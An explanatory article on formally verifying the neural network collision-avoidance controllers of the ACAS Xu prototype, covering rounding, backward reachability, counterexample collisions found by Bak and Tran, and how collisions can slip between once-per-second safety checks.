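# Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers: sampling intervals, rounding and idealised motion

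## What a closed-loop safety proof claims

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a machine, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, and chooses the next control action. The plant is the physical system it controls, described by equations of motion. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each affects the other. An action changes how the aircraft moves, and the aircraft's new position becomes part of the input for the next action. Closed-loop verification means trying to prove, using mathematics and computation, that this cycle never leads from a permitted starting state to a dangerous one. Simulation can examine millions of runs, but a proof must also cover the runs that nobody simulated, which always exist because positions, headings and speeds vary continuously.

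In each cycle of the loop, sensors measure where the aircraft are and how they are moving. At a decision point, the software converts these measurements into the network's inputs, runs the network once and selects the action with the best score. The controlled aircraft then carries out that action, unchanged, until the next decision point. Engineers call this a zero-order hold, and the time between two decision points is the control period, T. Because the aircraft moves continuously but the controller acts only at decision points, the aircraft is still following a decision made for the start of the period when the period is about to end.

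### The ACAS Xu prototype

Much of the research on this problem uses one example, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft (ACAS stands for Airborne Collision Avoidance System). According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu to keep the aircraft carrying it, the ownship, from colliding with another aircraft, the intruder. The system issues an advisory, a command to turn or not to turn, at regular intervals.

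The original design uses a lookup table rather than a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which every action has a cost and changes the odds of what happens next. They then computed in advance the expected cost of each advisory at each point of a grid of possible encounters. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the initial tables would have needed hundreds of gigabytes, and that coarser sampling reduced them to about 2 GB. That is still about four times the 512 MB that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives as the memory of a current flight management computer.

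Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The version that became the standard test case appears in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, who put its size at under 3 MB (Sheikhi and Bak say 5 MB). It takes seven inputs:

- the distance ρ between the two aircraft, in feet;
- the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder;
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's;
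- the speed of the ownship;
- the speed of the intruder;
- the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds;
- the previous advisory.

The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Clear of conflict leaves the ownship free to fly any course, but the analyses usually model it as flying straight.

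The controller is a set of 45 small networks, one for each pairing of nine values of τ with the five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and returns a score for each advisory. The controller issues the advisory with the lowest score. Choosing the network based on the previous advisory keeps the controller from switching back and forth between two advisories with almost equal scores. When both aircraft are at the same altitude, τ stays at zero and only five of the 45 networks are used. The control period is one second.

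This prototype differs considerably from the ACAS Xu standard that RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275. The table below compares Bak and Tran's (2022) description of the prototype, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, with Christensen and colleagues' summary of the standard.

| | Prototype (Bak and Tran) | Standardised ACAS Xu (Christensen and colleagues) |
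|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres | horizontal turns at one of two fixed rates | turns towards a target track angle, blended with vertical advisories |
| Record of earlier advice | the previous advisory, one of five | turn direction, target angle, reversals, coordination |
| Range | up to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) | up to 14 nautical miles, about 85,000 ft, head-on |
| Speeds | ownship 100–1,200 ft/s, intruder 0–1,200 ft/s | 0–600 knots, that is up to about 1,013 ft/s |
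| Update | once a second | about once a second |

It is harder to say how closely the networks match the standard's own logic. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, point by point with five horizontal tables, for which it cites ED-275. Each table takes up 944 MB and holds nearly 90 million states. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 per cent where it calls for a turn. The comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from compression, because the networks predate the 2020 standard and may have been trained on different tables. Whatever the cause, a collision found in the prototype, or a proof that the prototype is safe, applies only to the prototype.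 The standardised system would have to be checked separately.

### One decision and a whole run

Early work on the prototype checked single decisions. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built an algorithm, Reluplex, to check them. The third property, now a stock example, is that the network must not output clear of conflict if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It covers inputs where the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft, θ is within 0.06 radians of zero, ψ is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), the ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder flies at 960 ft/s or more. For every input in that region, the score for clear of conflict must not be the lowest. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours of computing.

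An open-loop property relates the inputs of a single execution of the network to its outputs, without modelling how the aircraft move. "The two aircraft never collide" is a closed-loop property. It covers every moment of every run and depends on both the network and the equations of motion.

The third property shows how wide the gap between the two is. Two aircraft at the same altitude and inside the region just described approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more. They start at most 1,800 ft apart, so they come within 500 ft of each other within about two thirds of a second. In that time a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by two degrees and moves the aircraft less than 15 ft to the side. The two aircraft therefore come dangerously close from every starting state in the region, even though the network satisfies the property. To avoid the encounter, the ownship would have had to turn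 many seconds earlier, in states the property doesn't cover.

A network that fails an open-loop property is not necessarily dangerous either. Under the second property, clear of conflict must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and that this behaviour is acceptable. Boniol and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tested the ten properties on the lookup tables. The fifth property requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. It holds on the table for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, the only previous advisory for which Katz and colleagues had tested it, but fails on the tables for previous right turns. Either those tables are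 wrong there or the property is too strict, and we cannot tell which from the property alone.

Open-loop properties depend on someone's judgement of what good decisions look like, whereas the closed-loop property specifies only the outcome to avoid. In 2020, Clavière and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved the closed-loop property for the 45 networks, which is that the two aircraft cannot collide, whatever their initial state.

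### The claim written out

Write sₖ for the state of both aircraft at decision point k, and aₖ for the advisory issued there. The network, N, computes the advisory from the state and the advisory before it:

aₖ = N(sₖ, aₖ₋₁)

The plant then moves for one control period with that advisory held constant. If F stands for the result of solving the equations of motion over T seconds, the next state is

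sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ)

Let I be the set of permitted starts and U the set of unsafe states. The safety claim is that for every start s₀ in I and every check time k, the model's state sₖ lies outside U. This claim has a definite meaning only if the model, the permitted starts, the check times and the unsafe set are all specified.

Bak and Tran specify the four parts for the prototype. The model, known in the literature as a Dubins model, moves each aircraft in a plane at constant speed v. Its position changes at the rates v cos(h) and v sin(h), where h is the heading, and the ownship's heading changes at exactly the commanded rate from the instant of the command. The intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect and the ownship obeys every advisory. A permitted start is any state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, just outside the range in which the system is active. The check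 occurs once a second, at the decision points. A state is unsafe if it is a near mid-air collision, defined here as a horizontal separation under 500 ft with vertical separation lost (τ = 0).

The model is the part of the claim that differs most from a real flight. Sheikhi and Bak list effects that a clean simulation leaves out, with plausible sizes: errors of 100 ft in measured position, weak turns of between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, strong turns of between 2.8 and 3.2, and a delay of up to a quarter of a second between issuing a command and acting on it. The largest effect they list is the intruder's freedom to turn. They note that the system is clearly unsafe if the intruder is faster than the ownship and turns towards it at every step. The claim therefore has to include some limit on the intruder, because without one it is false for any controller.

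The set of starts excludes any encounter that begins at close range, for example because the ownship's sensors pick up the intruder only at 20,000 ft. Many results have covered far less than the full set. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) describe earlier closed-loop work that allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty around particular test cases, and they mention fixed speeds as a common assumption. A "safe" verdict from such work covers only a small neighbourhood of encounters.

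A safety check made only at whole seconds can miss two fast aircraft coming unsafely close in between. Bak and Tran say that they chose the discrete-time version to simplify the presentation, and that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The unsafe set is also a choice. A pass at 501 ft counts as safe. The model has no altitudes and represents the vertical dimension only by the countdown τ, which either stays at zero or falls by one second per second. Neither case covers an intruder that levels off halfway down, so that the countdown stops or runs backwards.

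### Adding behaviours and replacing them

Every workable model simplifies, so whether a difference from reality discredits a proof depends on the kind of difference. A simple model is an over-approximation of a fuller system if it can produce every run the fuller system can, and perhaps some that the fuller system cannot. A proof that none of the model's runs is unsafe then covers the fuller system too, because all of the fuller system's runs are among the model's runs.

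For example, the fuller system might turn at exactly 1.5 degrees per second on a weak command, while the simple model allows any rate from 1.3 to 1.7. The model includes every behaviour of the fuller system, so if the model is safe, the fuller system is too. But a collision in the model may be a false alarm, because it may happen only at 1.7, a rate at which the exact aircraft never turns. Bak and Tran raise this objection to an earlier analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of the prototype. That analysis used an over-approximation and could sometimes prove safety, but its abstract counterexamples did not correspond to real ones.

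Other simplifications replace one behaviour with another. The main example in this field is state rounding, in which the analyst divides the state space into cells and feeds the network the centre of the cell instead of the measured state. Suppose the cells are 500 ft wide and the intruder is 10,100 ft ahead, a distance at which the network would output "strong left". The cell runs from 10,000 to 10,500 ft, so the network is given 10,250 ft instead, for which its output happens to be "clear of conflict". The ownship therefore turns in the original system but flies on in the rounded one. A second later the two aircraft are in different places, where they may receive quite different advisories. The model no longer includes the run in which the ownship turns, so a proof about the model does not cover that run. Bak and Tran, whose method relies on rounding, say that a proof that the rounded system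 is safe does not mean that the original system is.

The example also shows that a small change can move a simplification from one kind to the other. If the analyst had let the model take any advisory that the network outputs anywhere in the cell, the model would include both the turn and the straight flight, and a proof of its safety would carry over to the real system. The model would also contain many more runs, which would make it harder to prove safe.

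A counterexample is a run from a permitted start to an unsafe state. Unlike a safety proof, it carries over from the simple model to a fuller one if the fuller one includes the simple behaviour as a special case. In Bak and Tran's model, the intruder flies straight. An intruder that may manoeuvre can also fly straight, so a collision found in their model is still possible once manoeuvres are allowed. They make favourable assumptions because a system that has to cope with noise, delay and turning intruders ought at least to be safe without them.

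The argument does not apply to every idealisation. A real aircraft must roll before it can turn at full rate, so the instantly turning aircraft is not a special case of the real one. A collision found with instant turns is evidence about the real aircraft only after someone reruns it from the same starting state on a fuller model. Sheikhi and Bak provide such a model, a simulated F-16 with a 16-dimensional state. Counterexamples found with rounding need the same check. When Bak and Tran's analysis finds an unsafe run of the rounded system, they take a starting state from it and run the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft collide again, the counterexample is real for the original system.

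### What "sound" and "complete" promise

A verification method is sound if, whenever it reports "safe", the model it analyses is safe. It is complete if it always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample in the model. These guarantees are weaker than they seem because they cover only the model. If the model replaces some of the aircraft's behaviours with different ones, a sound method's "safe" verdict is still true of the model but doesn't establish that the aircraft is safe.

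Reluplex is a clear example of both notions. Katz and colleagues prove that its inference rules are sound and complete for questions about a single network. Soundness means that if the rules end in a refutation, no violating input exists. Completeness means that for every question, some finite sequence of steps leads to a refutation or an actual violating input. The proof covers the rules but not the program, which uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. They write that their safeguards against rounding error raise confidence in the program without guaranteeing its soundness. Their paper also describes a shortcut that has the opposite limitation to an over-approximation. The search may ignore a thin margin at the edge of a variable's range. Any violation it then finds is real, but if it finds none, the original question remains open.

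In 2022, Bak and Tran described the existing closed-loop tools for the prototype, which compute everything reachable from a set of starts, as sound but not complete, and as demonstrated only on small sets of starts. They prove both a soundness theorem and a completeness theorem for their own method. Under the soundness theorem, if the analysis returns "safe" for every part of the unsafe set, the rounded system has no unsafe run, given a check once a second and ideal motion. The guarantee they call completeness is unusual. If the analyst keeps making the cells smaller, the process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or an unsafe run of the original system. A proof would therefore have left the original networks formally unproved, whereas a collision replayed on them shows that they are unsafe within the model. Bak and Tran found a collision for the full range of speeds.

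## The attempt to prove the ACAS Xu prototype safe

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the prototype's 45 networks prevent every near mid-air collision. In their idealised model, the intruder flies straight, both aircraft hold constant speeds, turns are exact and immediate, sensors are perfect, and the system checks once a second. Each aircraft may fly at any speed in the operating range, the intruder may approach from any direction, and the two may be at the same altitude or converging vertically.

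Other closed-loop proofs for these networks covered much less. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues studied ten encounters in which the aircraft start on a collision course at the same altitude. They allowed some uncertainty in each starting position, for example 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other, and computed every position the aircraft could reach. The ownship stayed safe in all ten. But they used only the five level-flight networks and had the controller act every two seconds instead of every second. They also chose the encounters to test the tools and did not claim to cover all possible starts.

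### Searching backwards from the collision

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues worked forwards, computing everything reachable from a set of starting states. Forward analysis has trouble when nearby starting states lead to different decisions. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives the example of a robot driving towards an obstacle. If the robot starts slightly to the left of the centre line, its network steers it round the left side, and if it starts slightly to the right, round the right side. No run hits the obstacle. But many forward tools enclose all the reachable positions in one convex shape, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex shape that contains both groups of paths also contains the obstacle between them, so the tool can't certify the robot as safe.

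Backreachability starts at the obstacle instead. The analyst computes the states from which the controller would drive the robot into the obstacle one step later, then the states that lead to those, and so on. If none of them is a permitted starting state, the system is safe. In Rober and colleagues' experiment, the backward method certified a scenario over nine steps in 2.35 seconds, which the forward method had failed to certify in 0.5 seconds. The backward method also suits collision avoidance because a good controller leaves few states that lead to a collision, so the search may run out of states early.

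Working backwards from a target is difficult because a neural network generally has no inverse, even though the equations of motion can be solved backwards in time. The networks here use ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, so a zero output is compatible with infinitely many inputs. Rober and colleagues first ignore the network and compute all the states from which some permitted control would reach the target in one step. They then bound the network's output over that region and use the bounds to shrink the region. The result still contains every state from which the network would reach the target in one step, so a proof based on this over-approximation covers the original network.

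However, the excess grows with every step. In a test with a two-dimensional system and a network of only ten hidden neurons, the final region exceeded the tightest possible rectangle by about 22 times that rectangle's area. A refined version reduced the excess to 2.7 times the area but took two and a half times as much computing. Rober, Everett and colleagues also split the target into smaller pieces in a follow-up, *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), and cut the error by nearly another factor of ten for the same computing time.

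Bak and Tran find which states lead to a given advisory without inverting the network. They round the state before the network runs, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. They then run it on every candidate cell and keep the cells that produce the advisory. Jia and Rinard had used rounding in 2021 to check open-loop properties, and Bak and Tran extended the idea to the closed loop. Because the method only executes the network, it works with networks of any size and layer type, and a computer can run many inputs in one batch. The controller must have few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

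### The algorithm

The search has to move whole sets of states back through time without losing any. The Dubins model makes this awkward at first, because it contains the sine and cosine of the heading. Bak and Tran therefore describe each aircraft by its position (x, y) and the two components of its velocity (p, q). During one control period the ownship turns at a constant rate ω, in radians per second, and its motion follows

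dx/dt = p,  dy/dt = q,  dp/dt = −ωq,  dq/dt = ωp

Each rate of change is now a constant times one of the variables, which makes the system linear. The intruder obeys the same equations with ω = 0, so the two aircraft together have eight variables. If A is the matrix of constants and s the state, the state after t seconds is

s(t) = e^(At) s(0)

The matrix exponential e^(At) is a fixed grid of numbers for each turn rate. Multiplying a state by e^(−A) gives the state one second earlier.

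Multiplying a polytope, a region with flat faces, by such a matrix gives another polytope. Bak and Tran store each polytope as the set of points Vα + b for which Cα ≤ d. Stepping back one second in time changes only V and b, and cutting the polytope with a plane adds a row to C and d, so neither operation introduces approximation.

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. The advisories depend only on relative position and heading, so the intruder can always sit at the origin and fly due east at the moment of collision. Each cell covers a small range of ownship positions, ownship headings and speeds of both aircraft. It also specifies the last advisory and whether the aircraft were level or converging vertically.
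2. Take one cell and step back one second, using the turn rate of its last advisory.
3. List the grid cells that overlap the resulting polytope and run the network on the centre of each. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that one, so try all five possibilities. Keep a grid cell only where the network returns the advisory that step 2 has just undone.
4. If a kept grid cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, stop and report "unsafe", because a permitted start leads to the collision.
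5. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with what is left. If every grid cell returned the right advisory, carry on with the polytope in one piece. If some did not, cut it along the cell boundaries and follow each kept piece separately.
6. If no pieces are left, no permitted start leads to this part of the unsafe set. When that holds for every unsafe cell, report "safe".

One of the collisions that Bak and Tran found illustrates a single step of the search. At one point in that run, the aircraft are 18,809 ft apart and the ownship has just turned strongly to the right for a second. Undoing that second puts them 19,847 ft apart. In that earlier state, the network for a previous advisory of weak right returns strong right, so the state does lead to the later one. The search therefore continues from it, and the next advisory to undo is weak right. If another of the five networks had also returned strong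 right there, the search would have split into two branches.

The only inexact part is the shape of the initial cells. A range of headings and speeds forms a slice of a ring, with curved edges, and Bak and Tran enclose it in a polygon with five corners. For headings 1.5 degrees apart and a top speed of 1,200 ft/s, the polygon extends about 0.1 ft/s beyond the slice. The polygon includes every state in the slice, so this approximation can't cause the analysis to miss a collision.

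### What the two theorems guarantee

Bak and Tran prove the soundness theorem by contradiction. They suppose that the search returned "safe" for every unsafe cell but the rounded system still has an unsafe run. The unsafe cells cover the whole unsafe set, so the run's last state lies in one of them. The state one second earlier lies in the polytope that step 2 produces, and the network returned the right advisory there, so the search keeps the piece that contains it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier state, back to the start of the run, where the search would have reported "unsafe", contradicting the supposition that it returned "safe".

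The theorem applies only if the search finishes, and in principle a chain of predecessors could go back indefinitely without leaving the system's range. Bak and Tran mention this possibility but report that they never met it in practice. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Bak and Tran choose test points away from the edges of the polytopes to avoid numerical trouble there, which suggests that the program's arithmetic is inexact.

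After an "unsafe" verdict, Bak and Tran replay the run on the original networks, starting from a state in the middle of the set that the search found. If the aircraft don't collide, Bak and Tran halve one of the three cell sizes (position, speed or heading, in turn) and search again. The completeness theorem guarantees that this process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample.

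In the main case of the proof, the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Each advisory multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so the ball arrives in the unsafe set as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. Once the cells are small enough, one of them fits inside the ellipsoid, and tracing it back leads into the ball. If collisions happen only from isolated starting states, no such ball exists. Bak and Tran then argue that because computers store numbers with finite precision, the halving must eventually make the two systems agree. They concede that this case is less practical.

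The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the process takes. Halving all three cell sizes once multiplies the number of unsafe cells by about 32. Bak and Tran reduce this growth by refining only the regions that failed the previous search, which helps in finding a collision but not in proving safety.

A successful proof does not show that the original networks are safe, because each cell size defines a slightly different controller and the process stops as soon as one of these controllers passes. A coarse grid could therefore pass even though a finer one would have revealed a collision in the original system.

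### The full range of speeds

For the first attempt, Bak and Tran used cells 500 ft wide for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Four position cells cover the circle of radius 500 ft around the intruder. With 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, five last advisories and two vertical cases, this gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 unsafe cells. Each is a separate problem, so a server with 128 virtual processors could work on many at once.

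The proof failed because the search found unsafe runs of the rounded system, usually in under a minute, whichever order it took the cells in. The runs that Bak and Tran replayed on the original networks also ended in collisions. The table gives the four runs they describe second by second.

| Collision | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Separation at first turn advisory | Separation at the end | Steps |
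|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59,661 ft | 309 ft | 59 |
| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 54,540 ft | 254 ft | 62 |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 53,264 ft | 498.5 ft | 76 |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 35,437 ft | 471 ft | 158 |

In the "immediate turn" collision, the controller advises a weak right turn at the first decision point within range. The intruder, closing at about 1,170 ft/s, arrives in under a minute, before the slow ownship gets out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the ownship free to turn. Turning appears to have made matters worse. From the starting values they give, the aircraft would have passed about 493 ft apart if both had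 flown straight, just inside the unsafe limit.

The system caused the second collision, which Bak and Tran find particularly concerning. The intruder comes from behind, almost ten times as fast as the ownship and on a slightly different course. Going by the starting values, the aircraft would pass more than 4,200 ft apart if neither turned. At first the controller advises no turn. When the aircraft are 54,540 ft apart it advises a weak right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning right until the end. By then the ownship has turned through almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

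The usual evaluation of a collision avoidance system can miss such a case, because it simulates many encounters with and without the system and compares the number of near mid-air collisions. A system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes ten scores very well. Bak and Tran search for individual collisions, so good performance in other encounters doesn't offset the ones they find.

### Restricting the speeds

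Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They also halved the cell sizes, to 250 ft for position and 50 ft/s for speed. The search then eliminated every predecessor, which proved the rounded system safe. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million unsafe cells, the slowest of which took 63 seconds. This is the paper's main positive result, and it applies only to the rounded system. Bak and Tran do not report whether the proof also works with smaller cells.

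Just below that range, at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the search found unsafe runs again. Bak and Tran refined the cells until they found a run that also ends in a collision with the original networks, with the ownship flying at 964.1 ft/s. The rounded system was safe in level flight at these speeds, and this collision occurs only because the aircraft are also converging vertically, starting 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation. The controller advises no turn until the countdown reaches 70 seconds, when a different network takes over, and then advises right turns until the end. Judging from a plot of the run, Bak and Tran think the ownship would have escaped if it had stopped turning right in the last few seconds. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation runs out, only 1.5 ft less than Bak and Tran's safety property requires, so this run is weak evidence of serious danger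 at such speeds.

The system can also fail when the intruder is slow. In the last collision in the table, the intruder flies at 390 ft/s and the ownship at 111 ft/s. Bak and Tran call the trace 159 seconds long, although their table of the trace ends at step 158. The controller advises no turn for the first 55 steps, then turns the ownship weakly to the left for 86 seconds. By step 141 the intruder is almost directly behind, at a bearing of −179.3 degrees. One second later it has crossed behind the tail, to a bearing of +179.4 degrees. The actual direction changed by little more than a degree, but the network's input jumped from nearly −π to nearly π. At that step the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

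Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. The timing supports them, and nothing built into a network trained on bearings between −π and π makes it treat the two ends as the same direction. But the bearing also jumps in the other three runs, from positive to negative, without changing the advisory, so the jump alone isn't enough. When the intruder is directly behind, left and right turns are also mirror images of each other, so the lookup table that the network imitates might switch there too. Bak and Tran don't report either of two possible tests: comparing the network with the table at that step, or retraining it on the sine and cosine of the bearing, which change smoothly.

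Bak and Tran also compared their method's running time with that of an earlier proof. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used forward reachability on Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of the prototype with fewer and smaller networks. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, and the proof took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, but with the larger ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran checked all 38,400 unsafe cells in 60.6 seconds and found no unsafe run of the rounded system.

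A minute on 128 virtual processors is about two hours of processor time, so the difference is smaller than it looks, but it is still a factor of around a hundred. The two proofs also establish different things. Julian and Kochenderfer over-approximated the network and the motion, and their method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. Bak and Tran's proof covers exact motion and a controller that rounds its inputs.

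### Comparison with random simulation

Earlier work simulated 1.5 million encounters with the networks, using realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that we can't tell from this figure whether the noise or the controller is to blame. To see whether simulation could find collisions in a system already known to be unsafe, they ran 1.5 million simulations under their own ideal assumptions, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They repeated this 100 times for level flight and 100 times for converging altitudes.

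In level flight, each batch of 1.5 million runs contained 17.07 unsafe ones on average, or about one in 88,000. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million. Collisions are so rare in that case because the aircraft must be close together at the exact second the countdown reaches zero.

Simulation also found collisions over a narrower range of speeds than the backward search did. In level flight, the fastest ownship in an unsafe simulation flew at 452.3 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 881.6 ft/s. With converging altitudes, the corresponding speeds were 343.0 and 964.1 ft/s. The slowest intruder in the unsafe level-flight simulations flew at 927.6 ft/s, against 390.1 ft/s for the backward search. Bak and Tran's text at one point describes the intruder as the slow aircraft in these simulations, but by their own averages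 it flew at 997.8 ft/s and the ownship at 133.4 ft/s. The intruder figures are best treated as approximate, because speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 997.8 cannot have the reported standard deviation of 147.5.

Sampling starting states evenly from the whole range is an inefficient way to search for collisions, because in most of the encounters the aircraft never come near each other. When Sheikhi and Bak varied everything in a later benchmark, about 0.0008 per cent of their level-flight runs ended in a collision, which is close to Bak and Tran's rate. When they fixed the distance and the intruder's heading and varied only the speeds, the rate rose to about 0.6 per cent. A simulation that concentrated on regions where collisions are more common would therefore have found far more of them than Bak and Tran's did, though it still could not have proved the system safe.

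Sheikhi and Bak also tested intruders that held a constant turn instead of flying straight. With these intruders, between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent of the runs in the fully varied test ended in a collision, at least 50 times the rate for straight flight. The intruders did not steer towards the ownship.

### Later work on the same networks

No later method can prove the original claim for these 45 networks, because one real collision makes it false. The remaining options are to prove parts of the operating range safe, or to repair the controller and prove the repaired version safe. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight closed-loop problems of increasing difficulty for the networks. The easiest varies only the starting position, and the hardest varies position, heading and both speeds. They judged the hardest to be beyond the verification tools of the time, although they noted that rounding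 scales better. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a research project, begun in August 2023, to develop the rounding method further for controllers with few inputs. One plan is to store sets of states as decision diagrams, which can represent non-convex shapes.

The networks are still widely used, but mostly for open-loop tests, which don't involve aircraft motion. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes all 45, with 186 questions about single decisions and 116 seconds to answer each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), also open-loop, presents a way to bound the probability that a network violates such a property, and uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of its tests.

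The main closed-loop competition uses a different aircraft example, VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). VerticalCAS has nine networks with three inputs each and 20 neurons per layer, so success on it is weak evidence about the 45 larger ACAS Xu networks. Networks for vertical avoidance have also failed closed-loop checks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports thousands of regions with counterexamples for some previous advisories, even when the intruder flies level.

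Methods for verifying closed loops have also improved. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because known techniques scale poorly. They compute backward sets for nonlinear systems without rounding the controller's inputs, combine them with forward analysis, and report that their method clearly outperforms earlier ones on a set of benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests another method, which repeatedly splits the problem into smaller ones, on nine benchmarks from the 2025 closed-loop competition. These methods might settle whether the original networks are safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s or more, the range in which Bak and Tran proved only the rounded system safe. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a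 proof.

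## How a collision can fall between two checks

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for fast ownships by showing that no near mid-air collision occurs at any whole second. When both aircraft fly head-on at the top speed in the prototype's range, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft in a second. The danger circle around the ownship is 1,000 ft across, so the intruder can be outside it at one check, pass through it, and be outside again at the next.

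### Three intervals

The control period is the time between two decisions of the controller. The check interval is the time between the moments when the analysis compares the separation with 500 ft. The solver step is the short time increment in which most software computes the aircraft's motion, and its length affects the numerical error.

Only the check interval determines how long a collision can go unnoticed. A simulation could compute the flight in steps of a hundredth of a second, with a controller that decides ten times a second, and still check the separation only once a second. The finer steps would make the checked positions more accurate without adding any checks.

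*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Clavière and colleagues, separates the control period, the solver step and the check interval. The controller acts once a second, and the solver divides each second into ten steps. For each step, the solver computes a box that contains every state the aircraft could pass through, so the safety test covers every instant. Bak and Tran need no solver steps, because the matrix exponential gives the exact state one second earlier. Their search moves back one control period at a time and checks for collisions only at the decision points, which are one second apart. They could check more often, since the same formula gives the state at any fraction of a second.

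Users can easily merge the numerical step and the control period by accident. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, publishes an example simulation of the ACAS Xu networks with a fixed solver step of 200 milliseconds, chosen to reflect the regular updates of steering advice. This setting controls both intervals, so a user who shortened it for accuracy would also make the simulated controller update its advice more often.

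Checking only at fixed steps is also common outside the ACAS Xu work. Most methods for neural controllers assume a fixed control period, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), so the decision points are convenient moments to check. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) counts a system as verified if its reachable sets avoid the forbidden regions at every step from 0 to N and end inside the goal. Its model includes sensor noise and disturbances, but the state jumps from one step to the next, so there are no states in between to check. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes the same limit in controller design: discrete-time designs explicitly guarantee safety only at the sampling instants, and the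 system may become unsafe while the controller holds its command constant.

### The condition for a miss

Let v be the relative speed of the two aircraft, R the radius of the danger circle and Δ the check interval. If we treat the ownship as fixed at the centre of the circle, the intruder crosses the circle at speed v. The crossing is almost straight over one second, because even at 1,200 ft/s in a strong turn, the ownship's path deviates from a straight line by less than 8 ft.

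An intruder on a direct hit passes through the centre, so it travels 2R inside the circle and stays there for 2R/v seconds. If that time is longer than Δ, at least one check must fall inside it. If it is shorter, the crossing can fit between two checks. A direct hit can therefore go unseen when

vΔ > 2R

For R = 500 ft and Δ = 1 s, this becomes possible at a relative speed of 1,000 ft/s. The prototype's speed range allows much higher relative speeds. At 2,400 ft/s, the aircraft can be 1,200 ft apart at one check, meet half a second later, and be 1,200 ft apart again at the next check, which is more than twice the required distance.

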